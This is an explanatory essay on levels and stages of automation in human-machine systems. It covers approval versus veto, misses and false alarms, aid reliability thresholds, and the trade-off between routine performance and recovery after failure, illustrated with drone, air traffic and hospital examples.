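# Stages of automation, from decision aids to AI agents, and what each stage gains and costs

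## Automation, the operator and the ten levels of authority

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autopilot that holds a course is automation, and so is hospital software that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray, even though a doctor still makes the diagnosis. The operator is the person who works with the automation and has to step in when it fails, such as the pilot, the doctor, or someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then acts on it.

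Automation and autonomy differ. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, reserve the word "autonomous" for a system that needs no human input or guidance. Most automation falls well short of that and needs a person to do part of the work before or after the machine does its share. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in an American survey of research needs, described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

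Engineers used to treat automation as all or nothing. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better (improvising, judging) and what machines do better (repeating, calculating quickly), and a designer could assign each task to whichever did it better. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013) describes this division as static, meaning that designers make it only once. Such a division fits few real systems, because people and machines usually share a task. For example, an autopilot holds the altitude, but the pilot chooses it and monitors whether the aircraft keeps to it.

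Assigning tasks by what the computer can do also leaves the person with whatever remains. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, point out that the remaining tasks are often fragmented and hard to train for, and that the operator spends most of the time watching from outside the control loop. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, but pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

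### Four things to measure

Four measures recur in research on automation, and an arrangement that improves one of them can worsen another.

Routine performance is how well the operator and machine perform together while the automation works. With the autopilot on, it might be how closely the aircraft keeps to its assigned altitude. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does the task after the automation fails, such as how closely the pilot holds that altitude by hand in the minute after the autopilot cuts out.

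Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on the operator. A pilot who has to fly by hand, answer the radio and read a chart at the same time has a high workload. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was after finishing it.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot who is low on fuel, for example, needs to know how much is left, that it is too little to reach the destination, and when it will run out. Experimenters can measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning and questioning the operator about the state of the system.

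An operator can lose situation awareness while routine performance still looks fine. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose pilot did not notice a gradually failing engine because the autopilot kept compensating for it, which hid the symptoms. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the Pacific. According to the automation chapter of the design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a user cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

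### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

When people and machines share a task, designers need a way to describe how much of it the machine does. Most work on this question starts from a scale that came out of undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how people could remotely control vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors in deep water. Divers were near their limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do a one-off job on the seabed alone. But computers were getting small and cheap, so designers had to decide how much of the work to hand over to them.

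*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) shortened the original three-page table of levels to the form below. The right-hand column adds an invented example in which a remotely controlled arm has to close a valve to stop a leak.

| Level | What the computer does | The leaking valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help. The operator makes every decision and takes every action. | The operator studies the video, picks a valve and closes it with the arm. |
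| 2 | Offers a complete set of options. | The screen lists all twelve valves within reach. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. | The screen lists the three valves most likely to stop the leak. |
| 4 | Suggests one option. | The screen recommends valve 7, and the operator moves the arm. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. | The arm closes valve 7 once the operator presses "yes". |
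| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts. | The arm closes valve 7 in twenty seconds unless the operator presses "stop". |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator. | The arm closes valve 7 and a message reports it. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked. | The operator learns of the closure by querying the system. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to. | A message appears if the software classes the closure as important. |
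| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator. | The arm closes valve 7, and the operator has no say in it. |

The numbers only rank the levels. From level 2 to level 4, the number of options the operator sees changes, but the operator still chooses and acts. Authority over the action passes to the machine between levels 4 and 7. From level 7 to level 9, the machine always acts, and the levels differ in whether the operator finds out. Sheridan remarked in 2000, in a comment quoted by the sociotechnical-design group STS Roundtable, that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

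### Approval, veto and notice afterward

The largest steps on the scale are the one from level 5 to level 6 and the one from level 6 to level 7.

At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time. Researchers also call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. The machine's proposal may be the same at both levels, and an attentive operator with enough time would get the same result. But if the operator is distracted, overloaded or out of the room and does not respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 and not at level 5.

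Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the operator has time to check only 60 but judges those 60 correctly. If the errors are spread evenly, the operator catches 6 and never sees the other 4. Under approval, 54 good actions and no bad ones go ahead, but 36 good actions are left waiting. Under veto, all 90 good actions go ahead, along with the 4 bad ones the operator didn't see. Approval is the better rule when delays do little harm and mistakes do a lot. Veto is better for emergency braking, where waiting for approval could make the machine brake too late.

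At level 7, the operator loses the veto and learns of an action only after the system has taken it. The operator can then only reverse the action or repair the damage, so the harm from losing the veto depends on the action. An operator can quickly correct a wrong label on a map but cannot recall a weapon after its release.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment around this part of the scale. It analyzed 41 participants, each of whom supervised four simulated drones through four five-minute missions. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers along several roads. Someone then had to classify each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end the participant picked a road free of enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two targets in every mission and also mislabeled two whenever they did the classifying. They were roughly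 92 percent reliable at each job, and the participants knew to expect about 90 percent.

Every participant worked under four conditions, in varying order:

- In the manual condition (level 1) the drones found targets and the participant classified them.
- In the advice condition (level 4) a message gave the drone's opinion, and the participant still had to select a label.
- In the consent condition (level 5) the drone's label was already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
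- In the veto condition the drone labeled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could open the file and change the label.

The last condition's name is misleading because the drone's label took effect without a waiting period, and Rebensky and colleagues match the condition to level 7. The experiment therefore compares approval beforehand with notice afterward and does not test level 6.

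| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto (level 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Stress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Effectiveness rating, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better accuracy, lower workload and lower stress than manual and advice did. Veto did not differ significantly from consent on any of these measures, so the averages alone show no harm from removing the approval step.

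In the veto condition, however, participants left the most mislabeled targets uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. By the paper's count of 26 targets per mission, drones working alone would have got 22 right, or about 85 percent. The veto condition's average of 88.54 percent comes to about 23, so the typical participant corrected about one of the drones' four errors. The average in the consent condition was only slightly better.

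Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent was the best arrangement for this kind of work because it lowered workload while keeping people involved enough to catch mistakes. They also cite an earlier drone study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which the middle arrangement, where the machine acts only with the operator's consent, brought the largest gains. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy results. They give no significance test for the uncorrected labels, and the difference between one wrong road and two is a single person. The advice condition had no wrong roads but got the lowest effectiveness rating.

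The conditions also differed in wording as well as authority. A drone in the advice condition "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while in the consent condition it has "marked" him as one, and the authors suspect that the weaker verb invited doubt. Participants also had only five minutes in which to get bored. The drones never stopped working, so the experiment did not measure return-to-manual performance.

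### When formal authority and real control differ

A level describes who holds authority under the rules of the system. An operator may hold authority and still be unable to use it, as two cases show.

First, the veto window can be too short. To use a veto, the operator has to notice the proposal, find the relevant information, judge it and reach the control. If that takes fifteen seconds and the window lasts ten, the operator cannot veto in time, and the system in practice operates at level 7. Even a window longer than the check can be too short when proposals queue up. Suppose they arrive every twelve seconds, each takes fifteen seconds to check, and each expires after twenty. An operator who takes them in order finishes the first two in time, but the third expires one second before the check is complete, even though the operator never paused. The drone missions had a similar pace, with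 about two dozen targets in five minutes, and participants also had four camera feeds to watch.

In the other case, the system is at level 5 and acts only with the operator's approval, but the operator approves every proposal, so the approval step blocks nothing. The outcome is the same as at level 7, except that it comes later and there is a record that a person agreed. Operators can fall into this habit without deciding to, particularly when requests are frequent and nearly always sound.

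A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, because an attentive operator would also approve every proposal if all of them were right. The operator's response to wrong proposals is what distinguishes attention from habit, so a useful check is to plant some known errors and count how many the operator rejects. The two mislabeled targets in each of Rebensky and colleagues' assisted missions worked this way.

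The gap can also occur at lower levels of the scale. Niehaus and colleagues draw on a large survey of German workers, which covered machines and software that give people instructions. A substantial part of the automation it found was of decisions, with a person still carrying out the work. Because such a worker does everything by hand, they seem to belong at level 4, where the machine only suggests. If they can't realistically refuse the suggestion, level 4 overstates their control.

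### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Sheridan and Verplank's scale rates a whole task with one number. Human factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber built another ten-level scale that divides the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They designed it for work such as flying, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote manipulation, where an operator has several goals at once and little time. Kaber and Endsley set it out as follows.

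| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
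| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This adds a record of which part of the work the machine has taken. It also shows that a higher level of automation need not give the computer more of every part. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping to generate options, but the person takes back some of the implementation. At level 7 the computer generates all the options and the human picks one, while at level 8 the human and computer generate the options together and the computer picks.

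The table loses a distinction that the older scale makes. "Both" under selecting could mean that the operator must approve an action or that the operator may object to it. If nobody responds, the system holds back under the first rule and acts under the second.

When the functions are separated, an experiment can show which of them an effect comes from. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students eliminate colored boxes that drifted toward the center of a screen, with a reward for each box eliminated and a penalty for each one missed. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In some of the ten-minute runs, the automation stopped three times at unpredictable moments, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. Students eliminated the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They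 eliminated fewer when they and the computer generated options jointly.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports the results after a failure. Automating implementation helped most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, operators who had not been implementing the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating selection lowered workload and was associated with higher situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Thirty students is a small sample for ten levels, and a one-minute takeover in a game is a mild emergency. Even so, the effects differed depending on which function was automated, which a single number for the whole task could not have shown. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues similarly divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and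 implementing the action.

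## Four stages and what each does for the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues divide automation into four stages by the kind of work it can take over from a person. Unlike Endsley and Kaber, they separate noticing something from working out what it means, and they treat generating options and picking one as a single stage.

| Stage | What the machine does | What it relieves in the operator | Two examples |
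|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information acquisition | Gathers data and sorts or highlights it | Attention, meaning the work of watching and searching | A bedside monitor that tracks heart rate; an electronic display of flight data for air traffic controllers |
| 2. Information analysis | Combines data into a diagnosis or a prediction | Perception and working memory | Software that predicts which aircraft will come too close; software that marks possible weapons in X-rays of luggage |
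| 3. Decision selection | Recommends or chooses a course of action | Judgment between options | A satellite navigator that proposes a route; a cockpit system that instructs the pilot to climb to avoid a collision |
| 4. Action implementation | Carries out the chosen action | Manual work | An autopilot that holds an altitude; a pump that delivers a drug at a set rate |

### One patient through the four stages

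In an invented example, a 74-year-old man is in the hospital with heart failure. He takes spironolactone, a drug that helps his heart but can raise his blood potassium. His potassium this morning was 6.2 millimoles per liter, above the normal limit of about 5. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so someone has to deal with the result today. Without automation, his doctor has to find the number among dozens of others, think of possible causes, decide what to change and rewrite the prescription.

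At stage 1, the hospital's software shows the result in red and moves it to the top of the doctor's list, so she sees it at nine o'clock instead of at the end of her rounds. She still does all the interpreting, choosing and prescribing, and she has to check the results that are not red. Suppose the potassium had risen from 3.9 to 4.9 in two days. That rise is a warning, but the software would not highlight it because 4.9 is within the normal range, and a doctor who reads only the red numbers would miss it.

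Automating stage 1 can also remove work that helped the operator remember. Air traffic controllers traditionally kept a paper strip for each aircraft and marked it or pushed it out of line as a reminder. The British researcher V. D. Hopkin thought controllers remembered why they had moved a strip partly because they had moved it themselves (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). Software that marks the strips saves that effort but may weaken the memory. Hopkin raised this as a concern, and other experts thought the ways controllers made up for losing the strips might bring some advantages.

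At stage 2, the software compares the potassium result with the patient's drug list and names spironolactone as the probable cause. The doctor no longer has to remember all nine drugs and which of them raise potassium. The typical failure is a wrong diagnosis from incomplete or faulty data. The patient's family doctor may have started him on trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium, without the hospital's records showing it. Or blood cells may have burst in the test tube and leaked potassium into the sample, so the patient's real level could be normal. The doctor still has to ask what else the patient is taking, consider repeating the test, and choose the treatment.

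At this stage, the cases left to the operator are often the difficult ones. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes this pattern in security checks, where automation leaves fewer operators, who have more responsibility for harder final decisions.

At stage 3, the software recommends stopping spironolactone. This saves the doctor from weighing the alternatives, and it gives an inexperienced doctor on a night shift the same treatment rules a specialist would use. But the advice can be wrong or incomplete. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect wrong advice with automation bias, the tendency to follow automation into error, and missing advice with complacency, or checking the automation too little. The doctor might stop a drug the patient needs because the software recommended it, or forget to order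 a heart tracing because the software did not mention one. She still has to judge whether the advice suits this patient, who might do better on half the dose, and then change the prescription herself.

At stage 4, the software cancels the prescription within seconds, whereas a doctor might be called away halfway through and forget. However, a mistake from an earlier stage now reaches the patient before anyone has looked at it. If the cells burst in the test tube, he loses a useful drug because of a potassium problem he never had. He may become breathless a few days later as fluid builds up, and a doctor who did not make the change has less reason to connect his breathlessness to the cancelled drug. She has to learn that the change happened, check that it took effect (the nurse may already have tonight's tablet on the cart) and be able to reverse it.

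Each stage took a task away from the doctor and gave her some checking to do in its place. Parasuraman and colleagues make the more general point that automation changes what people do and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. Checking matters more when several stages run in sequence, because errors in one stage carry into the next. Suppose the flag, the diagnosis and the recommendation are each right 95 percent of the time when their input is right. If nobody checks between stages, all three will be right only about 86 percent of the time.

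### Misses and false alarms

Much of the automation at stages 1 and 2 answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a potassium level is dangerous or whether two aircraft will come too close. An error is either a miss, when the aid does not report a real problem, or a false alarm, when it reports a problem that does not exist. An alert about a real problem is called a hit, and silence when there is no problem is called a correct rejection.

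Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 potassium tests, of which 20 show a dangerous level, and its software responds as follows.

| | Dangerous level | Harmless level |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | 49 false alarms |
| No alert | 2 misses | 931 correct rejections |

The software is right in 949 of 1,000 cases, or about 95 percent. Yet only 18 of its 67 alerts are real, so a doctor who responds to an alert will find nothing wrong almost three times out of four. False alerts outnumber real ones because 980 of the results are harmless and only 20 are dangerous. Wrongly flagging just 5 percent of the harmless results produces 49 false alerts.

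The designer has to trade missed cases against false alarms. If the software alerts at a lower potassium level, it will miss fewer dangerous cases but raise more false alarms, and a higher level does the reverse. Only a better test or better analysis reduces both kinds of error.

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. Researchers use "compliance" for how readily an operator responds to an alert, and "reliance" for how far, when the aid is silent, the operator trusts that nothing is wrong and attends to something else. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, because operators learn that alerts are often wrong, and misses should reduce reliance, because operators learn that the aid can stay silent when something is wrong.

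Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who had two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and they watched a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read on purpose, so that checking it took some mental arithmetic. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that spoke up when it detected a problem:

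- The perfect aid announced all 40 problems and nothing else.
- The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 problems and also gave 32 false alarms.
- The aid prone to misses announced 8 of the 40 problems and gave no false alarms.

Both imperfect aids were right 60 percent of the time, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Average result | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
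|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time when a real problem occurred and any aid announced it | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Response time, all trials with a response | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Ability to tell real problems from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

When the aid prone to false alarms announced a real problem, students using it took longer to respond than students with no aid. They appear to have checked the gauge before believing the alert, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students with the aid prone to misses responded to its rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid, since every alert they heard was real.

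When the aid missed problems, students had to keep looking at the gauge to catch them, and they did worse on the other task, tracking, than with the perfect aid. But false alarms also hurt tracking, even during periods when the aid was silent, which the simple theory does not predict. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the aid as a whole, or that the extra alerts are distracting. They also consider that people may look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

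The students whose aid was prone to misses caught about 95 percent of the problems it missed. The aid missed four out of five problems, so they had good reason to keep looking. A hospital system that misses one dangerous result in fifty gives a doctor much less reason to look, so she is more likely to overlook a result it misses. An aid that misses fewer problems can therefore leave the operator less prepared for each miss. Wickens and colleagues studied this by examining the first failure after a long run of correct automation.

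Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. That holds for their experiment, where 44 percent of the alerts were false, but other evidence does not clearly support it as a general rule. *Separation Management*, a technical report for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), compared results across experiments and found only a weak tendency for aids with more false alarms to help less. Removing four data points, two of them from Dixon and colleagues' experiment, reversed the tendency. In one of the included studies, certified air traffic controllers gained more from an aid whose only errors were false alarms than from one whose only errors were missed conflicts, although the first aid was somewhat more reliable overall (75 percent against 67 percent).

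### How reliable an aid has to be

An unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for how unreliable an aid must be for this to happen. They gathered 35 comparisons (from 16 studies, by Rein and colleagues' count) of people working with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. In every study the operators could see the same raw data as the aid and knew it made mistakes.

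Wickens and Dixon measured reliability as the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including both hits and correct rejections. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid made performance significantly better than no aid, 0 if it made no significant difference, and −1 if it made performance significantly worse. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability and found significant differences between them. A straight line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), which means that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

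This scoring loses information, because a study with many participants can find a significant result for a tiny effect and a small study can fail to find one for a large effect. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the size of each effect. They dropped seven of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons gave this line:

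$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

Here *d* is the difference the aid made in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but the uncertainty is much larger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

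The threshold also depends on very few cases in which an aid did harm. Of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues used, only two showed any negative effects. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations, and one was the published version of the false-alarm experiment above. Without those two studies there would be no threshold to estimate, because the aids in the other ten either helped or made no difference.

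Aids with nearly the same reliability had opposite effects in different studies. An aid that was right 67 percent of the time improved performance on an artificial search task by about three standard deviations. In a drone simulation, aids that were right 64 percent of the time worsened performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. The search was the participants' only task, while the drone operators had several, and the aid was for one that was not their main priority. The amount of other work may explain part of the difference, but the studies differed in too many ways to be sure. How well people do without help should matter too, because an aid that is right 75 percent of the time can do little to improve the accuracy of someone who is already right 98 percent of the time.

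Overall reliability can also be misleading when problems are rare. In the potassium example, software that never gave an alert would be right in 980 cases out of 1,000. It would pass the 70 percent threshold but miss all 20 dangerous results.

Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a real system. US air traffic controllers had two systems that warned of aircraft coming too close. Conflict Alert projected each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead, and Conflict Probe also used flight plans to look up to 20 minutes ahead. The FAA wanted to know whether Conflict Probe was accurate enough to put on the main radar display, because controllers generally believed that it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts. The answer depended on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft the analysts counted as correct rejections. Conflict Probe's reliability was above 0.72,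 the top of the range for the threshold, when they included a large set of these pairs, and below 0.39, the bottom of the range, when they included none.

The 70 percent figure is therefore best used as a rough way to identify poor aids. An aid that scores 80 percent is not necessarily good, and a designer would learn more from the share of real problems it catches and the share of its alerts that are real.

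A good aid may also help less than its accuracy suggests, because people do not use it fully. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that gave its own answer and how certain it was. The aid would be right about 93 percent of the time if problems were present half the time and misses and false alarms were equally common. Person and aid together still performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the models the researchers used for comparison. Pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently. The participants mostly gave the aid's answers too little weight.

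### A profile instead of a single number

Any of the four stages can have a low or a high level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly describe authority over decisions and actions, but the same idea applies to gathering and analyzing information. In the potassium case, low and high levels might look like this.

| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Shows every result, with abnormal ones in red | Shows only the results it classes as abnormal |
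| Information analysis | Plots potassium against the dates when each drug began | Names one drug as the cause |
| Decision selection | Lists several changes the doctor could make | Settles on one change |
| Action implementation | Fills in the form for the doctor to sign | Cancels the prescription without a signature |

A hospital can choose the level of automation at each stage almost independently. Software might make the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor might enter her own diagnosis and have the software choose the standard treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore describe a system by a profile of its levels of automation at the four stages.

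Two systems for the same patient can have very different profiles. The advisory system collects his results, names the probable cause and lists possible changes, but it cannot change the prescription. With the ordering system, the doctor does all the thinking and types "stop spironolactone", and the software cancels the drug in the pharmacy, on the ward and in the family doctor's records.

| Stage | Advisory system | Ordering system |
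|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | ■■■ high | □□□ none |
| Information analysis | ■■■ high | □□□ none |
| Decision selection | ■□□ low | □□□ none |
| Action implementation | □□□ none | ■■■ high |

The two systems need different safeguards. If the advisory system fails, the doctor may misunderstand her patient's condition, so she needs easy access to the original results. If the ordering system fails, her decision may be right but never take effect, so she needs confirmation that each cancellation went through.

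It would be hard to say which system is more automated, because each is higher than the other at some stage. A system clearly has more automation when it is at least as high as the other at every stage and higher at one or more. Levels only put systems in order, so they can't show whether two steps of analysis amount to more automation than one step of implementation, and an average of the four levels would have no clear meaning.

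A profile also describes the German workers who take instructions from software more accurately than level 4 on the older scale does. Their profile has high automation of decision selection and no automation of implementation, so it shows that the software makes the choices while people do all the physical work.

### Cases that are hard to place

Some systems, even simple alerts, sit on the border between stages. Software that turns a result red when it passes a fixed limit is highlighting data, which is stage 1. Conflict Alert also draws attention to something, by making the labels of two aircraft flash, but it belongs to stage 2 because the flashing conveys a prediction of where they are going.

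A filter that hides data is more troublesome. Suppose the hospital's software removes all normal results from the doctor's screen to save her time. It is still sorting information, so it belongs at a high level of stage 1. However, hiding a result amounts to a judgment that the doctor does not need it, and that judgment can be wrong. A doctor who looks through a full list with highlighting can still notice the potassium that rose from 3.9 to 4.9, but filtering removes that result from the list. If the software hides results based on what they probably mean for this patient, and not just on a fixed range, it is also doing stage 2 work.

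Whether the operator can easily bring the hidden data back matters more than the label. Wickens and Dixon's threshold does not cover filters that hide raw data, because they included only studies in which operators could see all of it. An operator who cannot see the data cannot correct the aid's mistakes, so a filter probably needs to be considerably more reliable than an alert.

The stage of a ranked list depends on what determines the order. A list of test results with the newest first is stage 1. A list of drugs ordered by how likely each is to have raised the patient's potassium is stage 2, because the order expresses a diagnosis. A list of the same drugs ordered by which the doctor should stop first is stage 3. The last two lists can differ because the most likely cause may be a drug the patient cannot do without. A doctor who reads the list of causes as a list of drugs to stop is following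 a recommendation the software did not make.

Time pressure also changes the effect of a ranking. A doctor with ten minutes can go through all six drugs on the list, but if she has twenty seconds, she may consider only the first, in which case the ranking largely determines her choice.

A summary can point to a decision without recommending anything. Compare two summaries of the same patient's record:

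- Potassium is 6.2 and was 4.8 before he started spironolactone. Kidney function has declined slightly.
- Potassium is 6.2 in a sample that the laboratory marked as possibly damaged. His breathing has improved since he started spironolactone.

Both could be accurate, and neither tells the doctor what to do, so by their content both are stage 2. Yet the first would lead many doctors to stop the drug, and the second would lead many to repeat the test, so the choice of facts performs part of stage 3. Conflict Probe left more room for judgment. It showed how many conflicts it predicted for an aircraft, and the controller could then test a new route to see whether it would cause others.

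A hospital could test whether the software's summary of a patient's record works as a recommendation by giving some doctors the summary and others the full record. If doctors with the full record choose various treatments but nearly all those with the summary choose the same one, the summary is working as a recommendation. The hospital should then check it as carefully as it would check treatment advice, even though the software never names a treatment.

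## Degree of automation and the trade-off between routine work and recovery

A profile shows which parts of the work a system takes over. But anyone who wants to know what happens as automation increases first has to decide which of two systems has more of it. Researchers do this with the degree of automation, a ranking that combines stages and levels. It rests on three postulates, all of which assume that nothing else differs between the systems:

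- A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
- A later stage is more automation.
- A system that has higher levels and also automates more stages therefore has more automation.

The postulate about later stages makes it possible to rank some systems that can't be ranked by comparing their profiles stage by stage. Suppose one program only makes diagnoses and another only chooses treatments. Each automates a stage that the other does not, so comparing their profiles doesn't settle which is more automated, but under the postulate the treatment program ranks higher. Such cases are uncommon, because software that chooses a treatment has usually gathered and analyzed the data too.

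Even with this rule, some pairs have no order. The software for the patient with high potassium can illustrate each case.

| What differs | Software A | Software B | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Plots potassium against the dates when each drug began | Names one drug as the cause | B |
| Stage only | Names one drug as the cause | Settles on one change to the treatment | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Plots potassium against the dates when each drug began | Settles on one change to the treatment | B |
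| Both, in opposite directions | Names one drug as the cause | Lists several changes the doctor could make | No answer |

In the last row, software B works at a later stage but a lower level, and researchers have no scale for weighing one difference against the other.

### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call their main prediction about the degree of automation (DOA) the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They predict that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that when the automation fails, people do worse than they would have at a lower degree because they have lost situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A more automated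 version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate while it works, but should hurt the surgeon's performance more when it fails.

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found this pattern in an experiment in which 36 participants played astronauts moving a simulated robotic arm. One aid recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage at which the aids worked. In some scenarios, the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. Each later stage improved performance and lowered workload while the automation was reliable, but led to severe losses when it failed. The researchers recommended a medium stage as a compromise.

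Other experiments disagreed. Some found no loss after a failure, and some found that operators recovered best from a middle level.

### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. None compared an earlier stage at a higher level with a later stage at a lower one, so the team could rank the conditions in every experiment by degree of automation. If an experiment included a condition without automation, they ranked it lowest.

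A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the 18 papers reported them, so the team also ranked the results. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank; otherwise they shared a rank. The team then used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how well the ranking by degree of automation matched the ranking by performance.

To calculate tau, take every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also has the better result, and disagrees if it has the worse one. Tau is +1 if all pairs agree and −1 if all pairs disagree. This version allows for ties:

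$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_a)(N - T_p)}}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that agree, *D* is the number that disagree, and *N* is the total number of pairs. *T*ₐ is the number of pairs tied on automation, and *T*ₚ is the number tied on performance.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do significantly better with high automation than with low or medium, which do not differ. Of the three pairs of conditions, performance rises with automation in two, falls in none, and ties in one, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or +.82. Several experiments in the meta-analysis have this value. When no conditions differed, the team entered 0.

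They averaged tau across the experiments that had measured each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 | .042 |

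The signs of all these averages are consistent with the lumberjack effect. The minus sign for workload means that more automation lowered it, which is a benefit. But the individual experiments varied widely. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation in 12 of 16 experiments and got worse in one. Return-to-manual performance got worse in five of nine and improved in one. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

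### How strong the averages are

The evidence for better routine performance is strong, but the evidence for the other results is weaker than it appears from the reported p-values. All the tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Researchers can justify this when they made the prediction beforehand, as Onnasch and her colleagues did. But with two-tailed tests, the p-value would be about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness, and only the result for routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of .05.

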